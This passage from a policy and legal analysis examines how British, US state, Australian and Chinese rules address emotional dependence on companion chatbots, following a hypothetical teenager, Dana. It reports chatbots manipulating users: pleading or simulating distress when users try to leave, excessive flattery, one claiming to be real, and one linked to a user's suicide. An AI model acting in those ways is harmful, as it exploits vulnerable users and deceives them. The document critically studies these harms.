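Even a chatbot covered by the act may break no rule by making someone dependent. The act's main duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children, such as material that promotes suicide or eating disorders, and friendly messages may contain neither. When companies assess the risks to children, they must consider features that affect how much children use the service, such as autoplay, which the act gives as an example. But the harm they assess has to come from content, so this duty may not help Dana. Ofcom would find it much easier to act against a chatbot that discussed methods of self-harm than against one that kept a teenager up with questions about choir.

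### Britain's plans for 2027

The gap became a political problem in early 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualised images. Ofcom could investigate only because Grok was built into X. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) notes that an independent chatbot might have been entirely outside Ofcom's powers. The government promised to close the loophole, and two acts that could help it do so became law on April 29 (Osborne Clarke, *Online Safety*, 2026).

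The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content. This could allow Ofcom to regulate nearly every chatbot, with penalties of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* quotes the proposed power as covering "any provision" of the Online Safety Act, but only "in relation to illegal AI-generated content". Fostering dependence isn't illegal, so this power wouldn't help Dana. It may also miss some much worse conversations, because Stephenson Harwood warn that a chatbot can encourage self-harm or suicide without producing anything illegal. Encouraging suicide is a crime under British law, but the offence requires intent, which is hard to attribute to software.

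The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act is more useful for addressing dependence. It lets ministers require specified online services to restrict children's access to the service or particular features, for instance through time limits and curfews. These restrictions apply regardless of what the chatbot writes, so nobody has to decide whether a reply is illegal or harmful.

In June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said it intended to use these powers to bar under-18s from chatbots whose main purpose is sexual relationships, and to require general-purpose assistants to check ages before allowing sexually explicit conversations. On features that create unhealthy attachment, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the progress statement that set out this plan, promised only to keep looking at where the greatest risks lie.

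The government's July response to the consultation, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026), went further by naming emotional dependency as a harm and promising mandatory breaks for every chatbot user under 18. Among respondents to the full consultation, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, and 59% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who responded wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. People who answer a consultation aren't a representative sample, but the young people's answers suggest that parents aren't the only ones who want restrictions.

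The mandatory breaks aren't law yet. Experts will advise on their length and frequency, and later regulations will define which chatbots must have them. Chatbots typically used for business or customer service will be exempt. The first regulations concern social media and are due before Parliament by the end of 2026. DSIT promised the others within a year of July. Keir Starmer's government, which began the process in March, has since left office, but DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, still lists mandatory breaks among its topics.

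In Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, Lauro Fava, a lawyer at the firm, objects that the Online Safety Act is already too prescriptive. The objection is fair for the content duties, which fit a one-to-one conversation badly. It applies less to rules on breaks, because a company can build a timer without interpreting a definition of harmful content.

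Many children are affected. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more than adults, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. Ofcom published a discussion paper on AI companions the same day. The promised breaks would apply only to children. If the regulations required ten minutes off after every hour of chat, Dana's four hours would include three breaks, and she might go to bed during any of them. Nothing announced so far would stop the chatbot from telling her that it had missed her when she came back.

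## What do laws written for companion chatbots require?

Most of these laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to respond when someone mentions suicide. A few newer ones also address dependence, mainly in minors. From January 1, 2027, Washington and Oregon will restrict chatbots that make a child feel guilty for leaving, and from July 2027 California will limit children to two hours a day by default. How much these laws help someone like Dana depends largely on whether they cover general-purpose assistants and who can enforce them.

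### Four statutes compared

New York's law was the first of the four compared here to take effect, on November 5, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) followed on January 1, 2026. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) both take effect on January 1, 2027.

| | New York | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
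|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Simulates a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Much the same as New York's | Gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship |
| AI disclosure | Everyone, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Anyone who could be misled; known minors always, and every three hours | Anyone who could be misled; minors always, and every three hours | Everyone, at the start and every three hours; minors every hour |
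| Crisis protocol | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer to a crisis service | Prevent suicide content and refer to a crisis service | The same, plus further help if the user stays at risk | The same as California's, and covers eating disorders |
| Knowledge of age | No separate rules for minors | Company knows | Company knows or has reason to believe | Company knows, or directs the chatbot at minors |
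| Limits on engagement | None | Break reminder every three hours for minors | For minors: break reminders, no rewards meant to maximise time, no guilt at goodbye | For minors: no manipulative engagement techniques |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Private suits, at least $1,000 per violation | Private suits, at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general, and private suits for loss of business or property |

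The California column describes the law until the end of 2026, because a newer act replaces its rules for minors.

### Suicide risk, mistaken identity and dependence

Most of what the four acts require concerns suicide or users' confusion about whether they are talking to a person or a chatbot. Zweifel-Keegan writes that chatbot bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness", and parts of Washington's act fit that description well.

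The crisis protocols protect adults as well as children. The New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a companion chatbot to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and to refer the user to a crisis service. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does when someone keeps expressing such thoughts after a referral. The repeated referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine might satisfy New York's law, but in Oregon a company would have to show what else it did. Dana has never mentioned self-harm, so no crisis protocol would help her.

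The rules on disclosing that a chatbot isn't human vary more. California and Oregon require companies to tell adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. New York and Washington require companies to tell every user. Washington also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when the user asks. A Meta chatbot assured Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real, and Washington's rule could have helped him. The rule does less to prevent dependence, because people can become attached to something they know is artificial.

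One of Oregon's rules requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep a minor's chatbot from making statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking to a human. This may be another rule about identity rather than a ban on fostering dependence, even though the act's examples include statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user". A company could argue that "I need you" breaks the rule only if it would make someone think the chatbot was a person, which is unlikely in an app that displays an AI notice.

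Washington's act addresses dependence more clearly. For minors, companies must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw the user into an emotional relationship or prolong one. The act gives eight examples, including:

- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment when the user tries to leave
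- outputs designed to promote isolation from family or friends
- statements designed to discourage breaks.

This list covers most of the mechanisms that researchers have studied, and a state could check for several of them by reading transcripts. Its weak point is the word "designed" in the examples about praise, isolation and breaks, because the act doesn't specify whether flattery that arises as a by-product of training counts. The example about simulated distress has no such word, so it should be easier to enforce.

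Oregon's separate rule on goodbyes also partly avoids the problem of intent. When a minor wants to end a conversation, the company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from sending unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. But the rule doesn't cover the tactic that worked best in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a hint that the companion had one more thing to say, because the hint works through curiosity rather than guilt. Dana's chatbot, which asks another question when she mentions bed, would probably comply too.

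Oregon also restricts rewards and affirmations that a company uses "with the purpose of" reinforcing behaviour or maximising the time users spend. A plaintiff would need internal messages or test results to prove that purpose. California's SB 243 has no comparable rule, and its only provision on prolonged use is a reminder every three hours to take a break.

### Does a general-purpose assistant count?

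Suppose Dana's AI assistant remembers her earlier chats, talks about any subject and often ends a reply with a question. Its maker advertises it for homework and office work and has never called it a friend.

California's definition covers a chatbot that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Dana's assistant evidently fits this description. The act exempts a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but Dana uses hers for much more. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that the definition probably captures some general-purpose chatbots, because it doesn't require a system to be designed for companionship.

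Washington's definition is even broader, since it doesn't mention social needs. The act exempts only narrow educational tools that support a curriculum and don't offer open-ended companionship. The exemption would cover a program that drills students on the periodic table but not Dana's assistant.

New York and Oregon instead look at how a system's makers designed it to behave. According to the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, an AI companion simulates a relationship by combining all three of these behaviors: remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Dana's assistant does the first and last, but whether it asks unprompted questions is debatable. If she says goodnight and it asks whether she misses her old school, her lawyers would call the question unsolicited because it doesn't really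 respond to her message. The company would say the assistant was continuing a conversation she had started.

Whether these laws cover a general-purpose assistant may depend on their exemptions. Oregon exempts software that operates "solely" for purposes such as education or productivity, so an assistant that discusses anything probably doesn't qualify. New York exempts a system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A maker that advertises its assistant for study and office work has a good argument that it qualifies there, however the assistant behaves in use.

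Dana's assistant therefore probably falls under the acts in California and Washington, possibly under Oregon's, and probably not under New York's. The broader definitions can require notices and crisis protocols for chatbots that hardly anyone befriends, and MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* argues that both Oregon and Washington struggle to distinguish companions from customer-service bots. But a definition based on several behaviours is easier to escape. A company could avoid the New York and Oregon definitions by switching off its chatbot's memory, even if the chatbot kept flattering users and asking them to stay.

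A company covered by these laws may still not owe Dana the protections for minors. Oregon's apply if the company has reason to believe a user is a minor, and Dana's questions about tenth-grade chemistry would probably give it that reason. Washington's apply only if the company actually knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. If Dana lied about her birthday when she signed up, the company could argue that it didn't know she was a minor, since many adults study chemistry.

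### Who can enforce these laws?

In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the companion chatbot law. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703* (2025) sends the penalties to a suicide prevention fund, so Dana's family would receive none of that money.

Oregon leaves enforcement of its companion chatbot law to injured users. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that the act gives the attorney general no role, unlike the state's main consumer-protection statute. If no injured user finds a lawyer, nobody enforces the act. To make finding one easier, the act lets courts award attorney fees to plaintiffs who win.

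The companion chatbot laws in California and Oregon let a plaintiff recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The $1,000 is statutory damages, a fixed sum that a plaintiff can recover without proving how much the injury cost. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) instead lists California and Washington as the states that provide statutory damages, but Washington's act contains no such figure, as LexBlog also notes. The Washington State Legislature has written a $1,000 minimum into another statute, so it may well have left one out of this act on purpose.

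Washington instead treats a violation as a breach of its Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general can sue for an injunction and civil penalties. Users can sue too, but *RCW 19.86.090* requires an injury to their "business or property". In *Ambach v. French* (2009), the state's Supreme Court held that this excludes personal injuries and the medical costs that result from them. Dana therefore couldn't recover for lost sleep or therapy under this act, though she might recover a subscription fee.

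California's and Oregon's laws are broader, because they let someone sue over an "injury in fact". The phrase comes from the rules on who may bring a case, and it generally means a real harm to that person, which needn't be financial or diagnosed by a doctor. Lost sleep might be enough, though Dana would still have to show that the violation caused it.

### What is one violation worth?

Neither California's law nor Oregon's specifies how to count violations. PYMNTS's *Oregon Advances AI Chatbot Law With Private Liability Provision* raises this problem for Oregon, where the counting method could make a company's liability trivial or ruinous.

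Suppose Dana lives in Oregon in 2027 and the act covers her chatbot. On each of 60 nights, she chats for four hours without seeing the break reminder due after three hours. Each night the chatbot also sends her three messages meant to make her feel guilty for leaving. Her actual losses are $300, so she would prefer statutory damages.

| How the court counts | Violations | Dana recovers |
|---|---|---|
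| One continuing course of conduct | 1 | $1,000 |
| Each type of duty the company broke | 2 | $2,000 |
| Each night | 60 | $60,000 |
| Each missed reminder and each message | 240 | $240,000 |

If 10,000 young Oregonians had the same experience and sued together, the total would be $10 million on the lowest count and $2.4 billion on the highest.

Other privacy and consumer laws have produced figures like these. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company can violate the state's biometric privacy law each time it scans an employee's fingerprint without proper consent. White Castle put its possible liability at more than $17 billion. In 2024, the legislature amended the law to limit each person to one recovery. Courts can also reduce a total that is grossly out of proportion to the offence. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit told a trial judge to reconsider whether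 a $925 million award for about 1.85 million robocalls was constitutional.

An Oregon judge might therefore avoid counting every message as a separate violation. But the words "for each violation" make it hard to justify counting only one, and the uncertainty will help plaintiffs in settlement talks. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns companies about the combination of statutory damages and class actions for this reason.

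Dana would get far less in Washington. If she paid $20 a month for two months, her actual damages would be $40. The judge may triple them to $120, and the company would also pay her legal costs. If her chatbot was free, she would probably recover nothing.

Washington caps the increase from tripling damages at $25,000. Terms.Law's *Washington Consumer Protection Act Demand Letters* reads the cap as applying only to that increase, not to the actual damages. If an adult spent $20,000 on gifts that a chatbot said would keep their relationship alive, and could show that the company broke a duty it owed him, tripling would add $40,000. The cap would reduce that to $25,000, so he could recover $45,000 in total. Minors rarely have $20,000 to spend, but Washington's specific ban on soliciting such gifts protects only them.

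### California's Adam's Law

On September 10, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which bears Adam Raine's first name. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the bill. A year earlier, on the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless the company could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm.

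Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers Dana's assistant. The company must determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, which means it can't avoid its duties by not asking how old Dana is. If it keeps children out altogether, it has few other duties under the act.

The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, sets these defaults for under-18s:

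- A single session can last no more than one hour.
- Total use can't exceed two hours a day.
- Push notifications are off.
- The chatbot doesn't use earlier conversations in later ones. For 16- and 17-year-olds, there are some exceptions.

Only a parent can change these settings, and the company must provide the controls. Like the limits in Meta's settlement, the settings would halve Dana's time by default. However, the daily limit covers only the chatbots one company controls, so she could use up two hours on one company's assistant and then open another's.

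The act also requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or using flattery "disproportionate to the context". These bans apply regardless of what the company designed or intended, so they are stronger than several of Washington's. A chatbot that said it would miss Dana would be claiming an emotion. One that asked about her old school whenever she mentioned going to bed could be discouraging her from taking a break, though a court would have to infer that from the pattern.

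The restrictions on emotional support may go too far. If Dana told the chatbot that choir had become unbearable, a cautious company might have it change the subject or tell her to talk to an adult. The act protects age-appropriate information about abuse, bullying and other unsafe circumstances, but it doesn't mention ordinary unhappiness. These bans on particular replies are also the part of the act most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

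Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, the same penalties as under AB 2246, California's new design code. A social media law signed the same day has a penalty of up to $1 million per child, which the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) mentions, but that penalty doesn't apply to chatbots.

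Children and their parents can sue too, but on worse terms than under SB 243. They must show actual harm, there is no $1,000 minimum, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Dana might have qualified for statutory damages over a missing break reminder in 2026. From July 2027, the rules protecting her will be much stronger, but she may be unable to sue if the company breaks them and she suffers only lost sleep and unhappiness.

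There also appears to be a six-month gap in the rules for minors. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so it should take effect with the rest of the act on January 1, 2027. The replacement rules don't start until July 1, 2027. In between, neither act would apparently require California companies to remind a 15-year-old to take breaks, though the crisis protocol and the notice for users who might be misled would remain.

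If a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the act lets the company connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. News reports have overstated this duty. Lecher, for example, writes that a company will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. The record-keeping requirement could help families who sue, because they would have the transcripts.

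The same day, Newsom signed a narrower measure that bans the sale of chatbot toys for under-16s for four years. The ban makes limits on the toys' flattery or session length unnecessary, but it doesn't cover chatbots on phones.

### Other states and Congress

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with companion chatbot laws as of September 2026. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were already in force by then. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Other counts differ, partly because people disagree about which laws to include. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) includes 2025 laws from Maine, New Hampshire and Utah that Tobey and colleagues leave out.

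Republican and Democratic legislatures have both passed these laws, often by copying each other. Orrick notes that Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's. Colorado goes further on age by requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports, however, that Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill, HB 2311.

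The best-known proposal in Congress is the GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. In its original form, it would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. Chatbots would have to disclose that they aren't human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. The bill would also create criminal fines of up to $100,000 for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. It defines a companion as a system designed to encourage simulated friendship or emotional interaction, so the maker of Dana's assistant could argue, as in New York, that it built a study tool.

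The Senate Judiciary Committee has approved the GUARD Act, but it is not yet law. Banning companions for minors entirely would protect them from dependence more reliably than a list of forbidden replies. It would also take companions away from teenagers who use them to practise difficult conversations, and some would probably move to services that ignore American law.

Congress could also override the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal statute to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and this one excluded child safety laws from those the proposed statute should override.

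That exception would probably protect Adam's Law and Washington's rules on manipulative engagement. New York's law is more likely to be overridden because its notices and crisis protocols apply to users of every age. If Congress overrode such laws and kept only the exception for children, adults who depend on a chatbot would lose most of the limited protection these statutes give them.

### Australia and China

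Australia's rules cover companion chatbots but mostly don't address dependence. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered new industry codes in September 2025 that took effect in March 2026. The codes require companion services to keep children away from sexual material, extreme violence and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, typically by checking users' ages. Companies can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025, the commissioner also ordered Character Technologies and three smaller companion makers to explain how they protect children.

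These Australian codes cover private conversations with a chatbot, which Britain's Online Safety Act may not. But because the codes restrict harmful content, a company could comply fully and still keep a child talking until two in the morning with messages like the ones that kept Dana up, which were about choir and her old school.

China directly regulates the relationship between user and chatbot. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft barred companies from making social replacement, psychological control or addiction a design goal. It required them to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. It also required services to remind users to pause after two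 hours of continuous use, offer an easy way to leave, and not obstruct users who asked to stop. The final measures took effect in July 2026.

The draft covered adults as well as children, unlike the dependence rules in Washington, Oregon and California. It would also have made the bedtime question simpler to judge, because a Chinese official would have had to decide only whether the question obstructed Dana's attempt to leave, not whether it aroused guilt.

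The disadvantage is surveillance, because a company has to analyse private conversations for signs of distress to estimate how dependent someone is, and the Chinese government can demand a great deal from the companies it regulates. The draft combined protections against dependence with rules against content that threatens national security or the social order. An American legislature could copy the requirement for an easy exit without the rest. A general duty to monitor users' emotions would be much harder to impose, and adults might reasonably consider that intrusion worse than the dependence it was meant to prevent.

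### Do reminders and breaks work?

For long conversations, these laws most often require reminders, but there is little evidence that reminders reduce dependence. No published trial appears to have tested the three-hour notices that New York and California require. The closest evidence comes from other products, and most of it is discouraging.

A notice that the chatbot is an AI gives most users no new information. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that such notices could hurt lonely people by reminding them, when they are in distress, that their companion isn't real. Some people also confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and can't judge them, so the notice might encourage them to say more. This argument is based on related research, not a trial, but it is a good reason to run one before making the notices more frequent.

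Reminders to stop have had small effects on other platforms. TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for an hour. According to internal documents quoted in Kentucky's 2024 suit against the company, their average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107. Users could dismiss the prompt and carry on, as they usually can with a chatbot's notice.

A 2014 gambling study by Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths, the psychologist behind the six signs of addiction, found a similar result. It examined a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. In the sample, roughly 4,200 sessions reached that point before the operator introduced the message, and about the same number did afterward. The number that ended there rose from 5 to 45, so the message worked for about one in a hundred of the heavy sessions it was meant to interrupt.

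The timing rules in the statutes make a large effect less likely. A user who chats for an hour four separate times never reaches a three-hour reminder, and the acts don't specify how long a pause restarts the clock. Washington's hourly notices for minors would interrupt Dana three times before she finished her four hours, but they would only tell her that the chatbot is artificial, since the act doesn't require them to suggest a break.

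A limit that ends the session should reduce use more than a message does, although users may find ways around it. In 2019, China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of playing time and reported in 2023 that they had found no credible evidence of a fall in heavy gaming. Their data didn't distinguish children from adults, so they could have missed an effect on children. Children could also get around the limit by borrowing an adult's account.

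California's limits could fail for the same reason if Dana uses her father's account or opens the chatbot in a browser that has her age wrong. They are more likely to work than a three-hour notice, because the session ends unless someone removes the limit. If the chatbot also stops remembering her from one night to the next, she may have less reason to return, though nobody has tested that combination.

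Companies could find out fairly easily by randomly giving some teenagers an hourly reminder, others a compulsory ten-minute pause and others a pause with memory switched off, then comparing their total chat time and sleep after a few months. Adam's Law may encourage such tests, because independent auditors will have to describe how companies tested whether their protections work. But the first audits aren't due until 2029, the full reports will be confidential, and companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Character Technologies, with monthly advertising sales of about $2.5 million, would have been exempt.

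## Whom do these laws leave out, and what would protect them?

The strictest rules for companion chatbots protect only children. They do little for a lonely or mentally ill adult, for a user hurt when a company changes or withdraws a companion, or for someone whose chatbot has no maker that a court can reach. A narrow duty of loyalty would help the adult. Advance notice and support would help the person who loses a companion. Reformers have much less to offer someone who runs a chatbot on a home computer.

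### Lonely and mentally ill adults

American legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). The strictest provisions, such as Washington's rules on manipulation and California's two-hour limit, cover only minors.

Suppose Walter has just retired and lives alone. He talks to a companion app all evening and has stopped going to his chess club. The researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo told The State News (2026) that adults are most at risk of dependence during transitions, such as retirement, that cut them off from their usual support. Walter wasn't especially vulnerable a year ago and may not be next year, so a rule based on fixed categories such as age won't cover him.

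The case for leaving him alone is that he is an adult and may choose his attachments. No one would propose a law if he spent the same four hours watching television. Many users also say that companions help them. Browning cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which more than 63% said it had reduced their loneliness or anxiety. However, the sample probably missed people who had tried the app and disliked it. Users generally know that the chatbot is artificial, as Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) point out in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, and loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use.

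Some evidence also suggests that users keep a good deal of control. Yun and colleagues had 22 adults talk to a companion called Day for a month. Control of the conversation shifted from turn to turn, and participants always decided when to start and stop. But some felt "pushed" when Day kept probing a subject. Participants also averaged only about three and a half hours with Day over the month, which Walter might reach in one evening.

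Respect for Walter's autonomy is a reason to let him make his own choices, but it doesn't justify everything the company does to influence them. When he says goodnight, he has chosen to end the conversation, and a plea to stay works against that choice. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, most of the people who kept talking after a plea said again that they wanted to leave. Banning such pleas would therefore respect adults' autonomy at least as much as it would restrict it.

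Another reply is that a company that profits from a weakness it can detect owes more care than an ordinary seller. Fraser and colleagues note that many areas of law already impose heavier duties on those who benefit from other people's reliance. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) adds that a doctor or lawyer serves people who are already vulnerable, while a companion's maker helps create the vulnerability by giving the chatbot a memory and a warm persona. Lange compares the maker to a financial firm that trains its advisers to win clients' deep trust and can't then escape its obligations by saying it promised nothing.

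This is a moral argument, and a court would still need to find a legal duty. The argument also depends on what the company can detect. OpenAI predicts which users are under 18 and moves some distressed users to a less emotive model, so it can look for vulnerability, but it admits that reliable detection is hard. A fair rule might hold a company responsible for what its ordinary records show, such as a user who tries to leave every night but stays for another two hours.

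Mental illness complicates the autonomy argument but doesn't refute it. Browning describes a Belgian man who died by suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot on the Chai app, which had told him they would live together "in paradise". A law covering only minors would not have protected him. Yet most people with a mental illness can make their own decisions, and a rule that treated them all as children would give them a reason to hide their illness. One compromise is to let adults commit to limits in advance. In Britain, people can exclude themselves from all licensed gambling websites for a fixed period and can't reverse the decision early. Walter could similarly set a bedtime that the chatbot couldn't talk him out of.

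### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

In February 2023, a Replika update abruptly ended erotic role-play with companions that users had talked to for months or years. Users called the changed companions "cold" or "lobotomized".

Character.AI gave more warning when it ended open-ended chat for minors. It announced the change on October 29, 2025, limited minors to two hours a day, and lowered that limit until November 25. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this affected about 10% of 20 million users. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*, the bioethicist Jodi Halpern supported the ban but warned that children might feel as though a best friend had died, and that suicidal behaviour had sometimes followed an abrupt loss. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, wanted a slower reduction and help finding clinicians,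 whereas the company had offered lists of mental health resources.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice and said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. But ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so the true number may have been several times higher.

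Many users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o wanted more than the model's return. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts from the campaign. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to the model. Among those that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship. These campaigners can't represent everyone who lost the model. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

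How a relationship with a companion ends seems to matter. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, closely read about 800 Reddit posts on losing a companion. People who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to restore what they had lost, and one described being "addicted" to the cycle. People who chose to end the relationship reported more closure, although the researchers' summary of patterns also lists repeated repair attempts for this group. If this is right, a firm end date is kinder than hints that the companion may come back, and OpenAI chose a bad way to end one by removing it, bringing it back and removing it again.

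American law has not settled whether a chatbot company has a legal duty to end such a relationship safely, and terms of service usually let the company change or stop the product whenever it likes. Walter's lawyers could cite the rule that a doctor who stops treating a patient must ordinarily give the patient time to find another. They could also cite the Florida rule on foreseeable risks that Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*. After Replika, a companion's maker would have difficulty arguing that users' distress was unforeseeable. Recovering damages would be harder, since courts are reluctant to compensate grief without a diagnosed injury.

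Such a duty could require a company to give notice, reduce the service gradually, set a definite end date and help people who take the shutdown badly, though it couldn't require the company to run a companion forever.

Strict liability could make ending a service more harmful to users if it covers only injuries from using the chatbot. Suppose a company decides to stop serving 10,000 dependent users, and that cutting them off immediately would seriously injure 8 of them through sudden loss. Suppose also that reducing their access over two months would injure 2 through loss and 3 through continued use, or three fewer people in total. If courts award $1 million for each injury from use and nothing for injuries from withdrawal, the company would pay $3 million for the gradual reduction and nothing for the immediate cutoff.

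Being careful wouldn't protect the company from strict liability. A legislature could fix the incentive by making companies liable for withdrawal too. The sudden ban would then cost $8 million and the reduction $5 million. The legislature could also make a company liable only for negligence while it winds down, provided it follows an approved plan. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether liability influenced its decision to retire GPT-4o. It retired the model three months after seven lawsuits blamed it, but said it did so because most people had moved to newer models.

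### When there is nobody to sue

Many capable models are free to download. With a good enough computer, Walter could run one at home, give it a name and a memory, and talk to it without a company's involvement. Lange points out that nobody else could then rewrite his companion. Some of the GPT-4o campaigners asked for downloadable models for this reason. But while running the model himself would protect Walter from losing his companion, it would also leave him with nobody to hold responsible if it harmed him.

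Walter could try to sue the model's developer, but the developer would answer that it had released a general-purpose component and that he had built the companion himself. In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Even if Walter won, the developer couldn't recall the copies already on people's computers.

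Australia regulates one point in this chain. Fraser and colleagues describe its industry code, which covers sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These sites must accept complaints, report to the regulator, and require their customers to follow Australian law and the code. That could keep some dangerous models from spreading. However, the code mainly addresses harmful content, so a model that is just very good at keeping Walter company would probably be allowed.

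The operator of a small foreign app may be outside an American court's jurisdiction, and a judgment is hard to collect if the company's money is abroad. Officials can instead pressure app stores and payment firms. The European directive also lets an injured person seek compensation from an importer or an authorised representative, and it allows member states to set up compensation schemes for when nobody liable can pay. Such a scheme may be the only realistic source of money for someone hurt by an app that has disappeared.

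### How far the main proposals reach

| Proposal | Lonely or ill adult | User whose companion changes or ends | User with no reachable operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty or care | Helps, if it covers adults | Helps, if it includes a safe ending | No |
| Limits on optimising for time spent | Helps with pleas and rewards, less with warmth | Slightly, by reducing attachment beforehand | Only if the model's developer obeyed the limits |
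| Stricter rules for romantic roles | Only if the dependence is romantic | Could do harm if a company applies them suddenly | No |
| Independent audits | Helps, if auditors test for dependence | Helps, if auditors review major updates | Can warn users but not change their copies |
| Compulsory insurance | Pays only for injuries the law recognises | Pays only if the company had a duty | Only if app stores demand proof of cover |
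| Data portability and support for leaving | Helps someone who wants to leave | Helps | A downloaded model is already portable |

### Duties of loyalty and care

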